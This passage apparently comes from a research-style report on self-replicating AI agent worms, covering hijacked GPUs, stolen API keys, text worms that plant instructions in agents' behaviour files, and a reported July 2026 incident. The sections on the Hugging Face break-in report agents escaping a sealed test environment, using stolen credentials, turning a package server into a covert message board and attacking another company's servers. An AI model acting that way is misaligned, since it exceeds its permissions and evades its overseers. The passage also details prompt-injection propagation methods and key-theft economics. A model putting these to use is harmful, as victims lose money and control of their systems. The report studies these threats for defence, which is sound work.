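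Cloud providers protect the building and the hardware, but customers usually set their own passwords and patch their own software, so a careless customer can leave a GPU exposed even in a well-run data centre. A thief with a customer's cloud login might also be able to start new GPU machines and leave the customer with the bill.

### How long a hijacker can stay

Criminals already steal computing power to mine cryptocurrency, which earns them coins in return for calculations. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) describes a hijacked server that passed requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026) adds that the security company Darktrace spotted the server on 12 June, when it downloaded a common mining program and repeatedly contacted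 known mining addresses.

Cryptocurrency miners can be detected by their traffic to known mining addresses. An agent running its own model on a hijacked machine wouldn't need to contact those addresses, but it would keep the GPU busy and would have to attack other machines to spread. Published mining cases are also a poor guide to how long theft lasts, because they include only thieves who were caught.

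It is possible to work out how long a hijacked GPU would need to stay hidden. In the Toronto experiments, one GPU supported about 1.45 new copies a day, and about one new copy in ten would have come with a working GPU. If owners reclaim each GPU after L days, then on average

new GPUs per hijacked GPU = 1.45 × 0.10 × L

Each hijacked GPU would have to go unnoticed for more than about seven days for the worm to keep growing. Mandiant's median time to detect an intrusion is 10 days, which would be long enough. If only one infected machine in a hundred supplied a GPU, the threshold would rise to 69 days.

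An attacker can avoid installing a model by looking for machines that already run one. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on a malicious agent that looks for exposed language models to hijack and recruits other agents into a cryptomining operation. The attacker doesn't have to copy any model weights, and the mined coins could help pay for the next attack. The model's owner can stop the attack by requiring a login.

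### Stolen account keys

An agent that uses a hosted model has to copy only its harness and an account key of perhaps a hundred characters, so it can run on nearly any computer with an internet connection.

Malware began using other people's AI models in 2025. That July, Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, a program that used a Qwen model hosted on Hugging Face to generate commands, then ran them on the victim's machine. In August, attackers planted code in Nx, a popular tool for building software, that used AI coding assistants already installed on victims' computers to search for valuable files. Neither program copied itself. Guan and colleagues also cite a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed that November, in which the coding agent Claude Code did 80 to 90 percent of the work and people stepped in at four to six decision points.

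METR itself lost a key this way. An attacker found an agent system that METR had deployed, asked an agent for its key, and used the key for three weeks. METR (2026) valued the stolen usage at about $600,000, though the model's developer had supplied the credits free. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* confirms that the thieves were outside attackers, not AI agents. Over three weeks, $600,000 is about $1,200 an hour, enough to rent 600 to 1,200 A100s around the clock. A thief would have to take over at least 75 eight-GPU servers to hijack that many.

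METR said its own heavy usage was one reason it noticed nothing. Its staff were used to running huge evaluations and seeing odd error messages during them. Its later study of the Hugging Face break-in alone used roughly $400,000 of credits. Theft is hardest to notice in the accounts of customers who already use a lot of computing, and those accounts also tend to be the most valuable.

Thieves now search for keys automatically. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes six cloud machines that stole 53 decoy Amazon credentials in six days. Within ten seconds of each theft, they tried the credential on the cheapest model available through Bedrock. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that Google found an exposed criminal server holding more than 23,800 secrets, including keys for cloud platforms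 and AI services. Google also found that the average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026, which suggests demand is growing faster than supply.

The closest thing so far to METR's self-funding population ran from 3 October to 5 November 2026. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, attackers used agents built on Artex, an open-source security-testing tool, to find AI applications exposed on the web and steal their API keys. The agents checked that each key worked and added it to a shared pool, which paid for the model requests used in further thefts. Amazon, which discovered the campaign, called it a "self-sustaining operation". Amazon didn't report that the agents copied themselves, and people had told them which countries to work through and which targets to avoid.

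Such a loop keeps going if each key pays for finding more than one new key before it stops working. If finding a working key took $50 worth of model requests (an invented figure), a key with a $40 spending limit couldn't pay for finding another, while one like METR's could pay for finding 12,000. Spending limits would therefore help a lot even where owners are slow to notice a theft.

Revoking stolen keys quickly also limits how many thieves can use at once. If they gain n keys a day and each lasts L days, they hold about n × L working keys at any time. At nine a day, the rate in hrbrmstr's decoys, they would hold about 190 if keys lasted three weeks, but at most about nine if owners or providers revoked every key within a day.

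Using someone else's model also reveals the thief's activity to whoever runs it, because every request contains the agent's working context. Amazon learned how the Artex campaign worked when the agents sent requests containing records of their operations to decoys that looked like ordinary model services. A provider sees the same kind of information for every customer, but it has to pick out the criminal requests from a very large number of legitimate ones.

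Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which Darktrace took over a developer's machine and gave the Claude Code agent on it nine jobs in plain English. The researchers sent the jobs through a feature that stores notes for agents, and received a 1 GB file through another Anthropic service. All the traffic went to the address that Claude Code normally uses, so a victim's network staff might see nothing unusual. Darktrace has not seen criminals do this. It found that an ordinary key could reach the notes feature but a more limited kind of login could not, and it recommends keys that expire quickly and give as little access as possible.

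Guan and colleagues did not let their prototype use keys or cloud computing, because they wanted to show that a worm could spread beyond the control of any model provider. They expect that a future worm could use both stolen keys and hijacked GPUs, and so depend less on finding GPUs inside each network. If providers revoked its keys, it could fall back on the hijacked GPUs, which are fewer and slower to acquire.

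### Worms made of text

A text worm spreads between AI agents that people already run, so it doesn't need its own API key or GPU. Its payload is a set of written instructions, probably a few kilobytes long, and the victim already supplies the model, the account and the harness.

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a worm on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active instances. Many OpenClaw agents take part in group chats and can run commands on their owners' computers. In the tests, a message from one agent led another to add the worm's instructions to a file that governs its behaviour. The second agent read that file whenever it restarted, carried out the instructions and passed them on to other agents.

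The researchers ran 2,250 trials on a closed test system with five models. The complete cycle succeeded in 63 percent of trials, from 84 percent with Minimax-M2.5 to 40 percent with Kimi-K2.5. Each trial allowed up to three attempts. Against DeepSeek-V3.2, 54 percent of trials succeeded on the first attempt and 78 percent within three.

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of passing on the instructions. They also ran 90 chains of up to five hops, apparently with Minimax-M2.5, the least resistant model.

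| Route | Complete cycle, all models | Success per hop in chains | Average chain length | What defenders can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a web page | 51% | 86% | 4.1 hops | the page |
| Add-on from a public marketplace | 82% | 96% | 4.8 hops | the add-on |
| Text written out by each agent | 55% | 74% | 3.0 hops | each infected agent |

The web page and the add-on deliver identical instructions every time, but each exists in one place, where somebody can take it down. When agents write the instructions themselves, there is nothing central to remove, and the wording varies enough to get past a filter that looks for exact text. But the instructions become vaguer each time they are rewritten, until agents stop following them. If each hop succeeds 74 percent of the time, a chain has a 22 percent chance of completing five hops, compared with 82 percent for the add-on.

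The team also projected an outbreak among all 40,000 instances. They assumed that each infected agent meets five others per cycle of interaction, and that owners clean up 5 percent of infections per cycle. With p as the success rate and c as the share cleaned, infections settle at

share infected = 1 − [−ln(1 − c)] ÷ ln(1 + 5p)

For Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, p is 0.40 and the result is 95 percent. Even if owners cleaned half of the infected agents in every cycle, the infected share would settle at 37 percent for Kimi-K2.5 and 58 percent for Minimax-M2.5, because cleaned agents can catch the worm again.

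These results depend heavily on the assumption that any agent can meet any other. Real agents mostly belong to a few chat groups, and an outbreak in one group might never reach the next. The model doesn't specify how long a cycle lasts, so it can't give a doubling time in hours. The population of 40,000 is also small, about half the number of machines Slammer infected. The projection still shows that cleanup is a weak defence if nothing stops reinfection.

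Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, got a text worm to pass between three different agent programs in three hops, with no human action after the first message. They worded it to survive being summarised, which weakens the hope that instructions always fade as agents retell them. Its speed depended mostly on how often the agents checked for scheduled tasks. Both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time, though these are small models from 2024 and 2025.

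Defences exist for both designs. OpenClaw's sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, stopped AgentWorm completely, but Zhang and colleagues found that none of the deployments they observed had the critical controls switched on. Zha and Wang built a defence that tracks which files untrusted text has reached and stops an agent from reading them back in while it can still take risky actions, such as messaging other agents. It blocked every attack they tried, but they tested it on only one program. Their proof that it works in general assumes that the software tracks all untrusted text.

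Text worms could also spread through a mix of agents even if no single kind could sustain them. Suppose each infected office assistant infects on average 0.7 other office assistants and 0.4 coding agents, and each infected coding agent infects 0.7 other coding agents and 0.4 office assistants. Neither kind alone could keep an outbreak going, but together each infection leads to 1.1 more, so the worm spreads. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, works through a similar illustrative example in which the combined figure is 1.092, and controls on how agents store and exchange text cut it to 0.381. Matsuoka's main concern is a hidden instruction that lies dormant in many agents until a later message triggers it, and as of 5 August 2026 he had found no public record of that whole sequence happening.

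The companies that host the models can act against text worms, because every infected agent keeps sending them requests. But each account belongs to a legitimate customer, so closing it would punish the victim. Training models to refuse the worm's instructions would be less disruptive. The gap between 84 and 40 percent shows how much the choice of model matters.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test broke into Hugging Face. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, writes in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* that the agents were fixed on solving ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, and used stolen credentials among other methods. It classes their escape from a sealed research environment to the open internet as unauthorised resource acquisition.

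Willison summarises the findings of METR's (2026) investigation at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate by using a software package server as a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later joined the attack.

Hardly any of the five quantities applies to this episode, although it looks like a worm outbreak, with hundreds of agents acting together on another company's servers. OpenAI had started the 1,200 agents, so there was no generation time or doubling time to measure. They exchanged only messages and files. The models choosing their commands presumably ran on computers OpenAI controlled, as hosted models do, so the agents would not have had to find a GPU or move any weights.

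OpenAI could therefore have ended the attack by stopping the agents, which nobody could do to a worm that carried its own weights. But it had to know about the attack first. The break-in took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.
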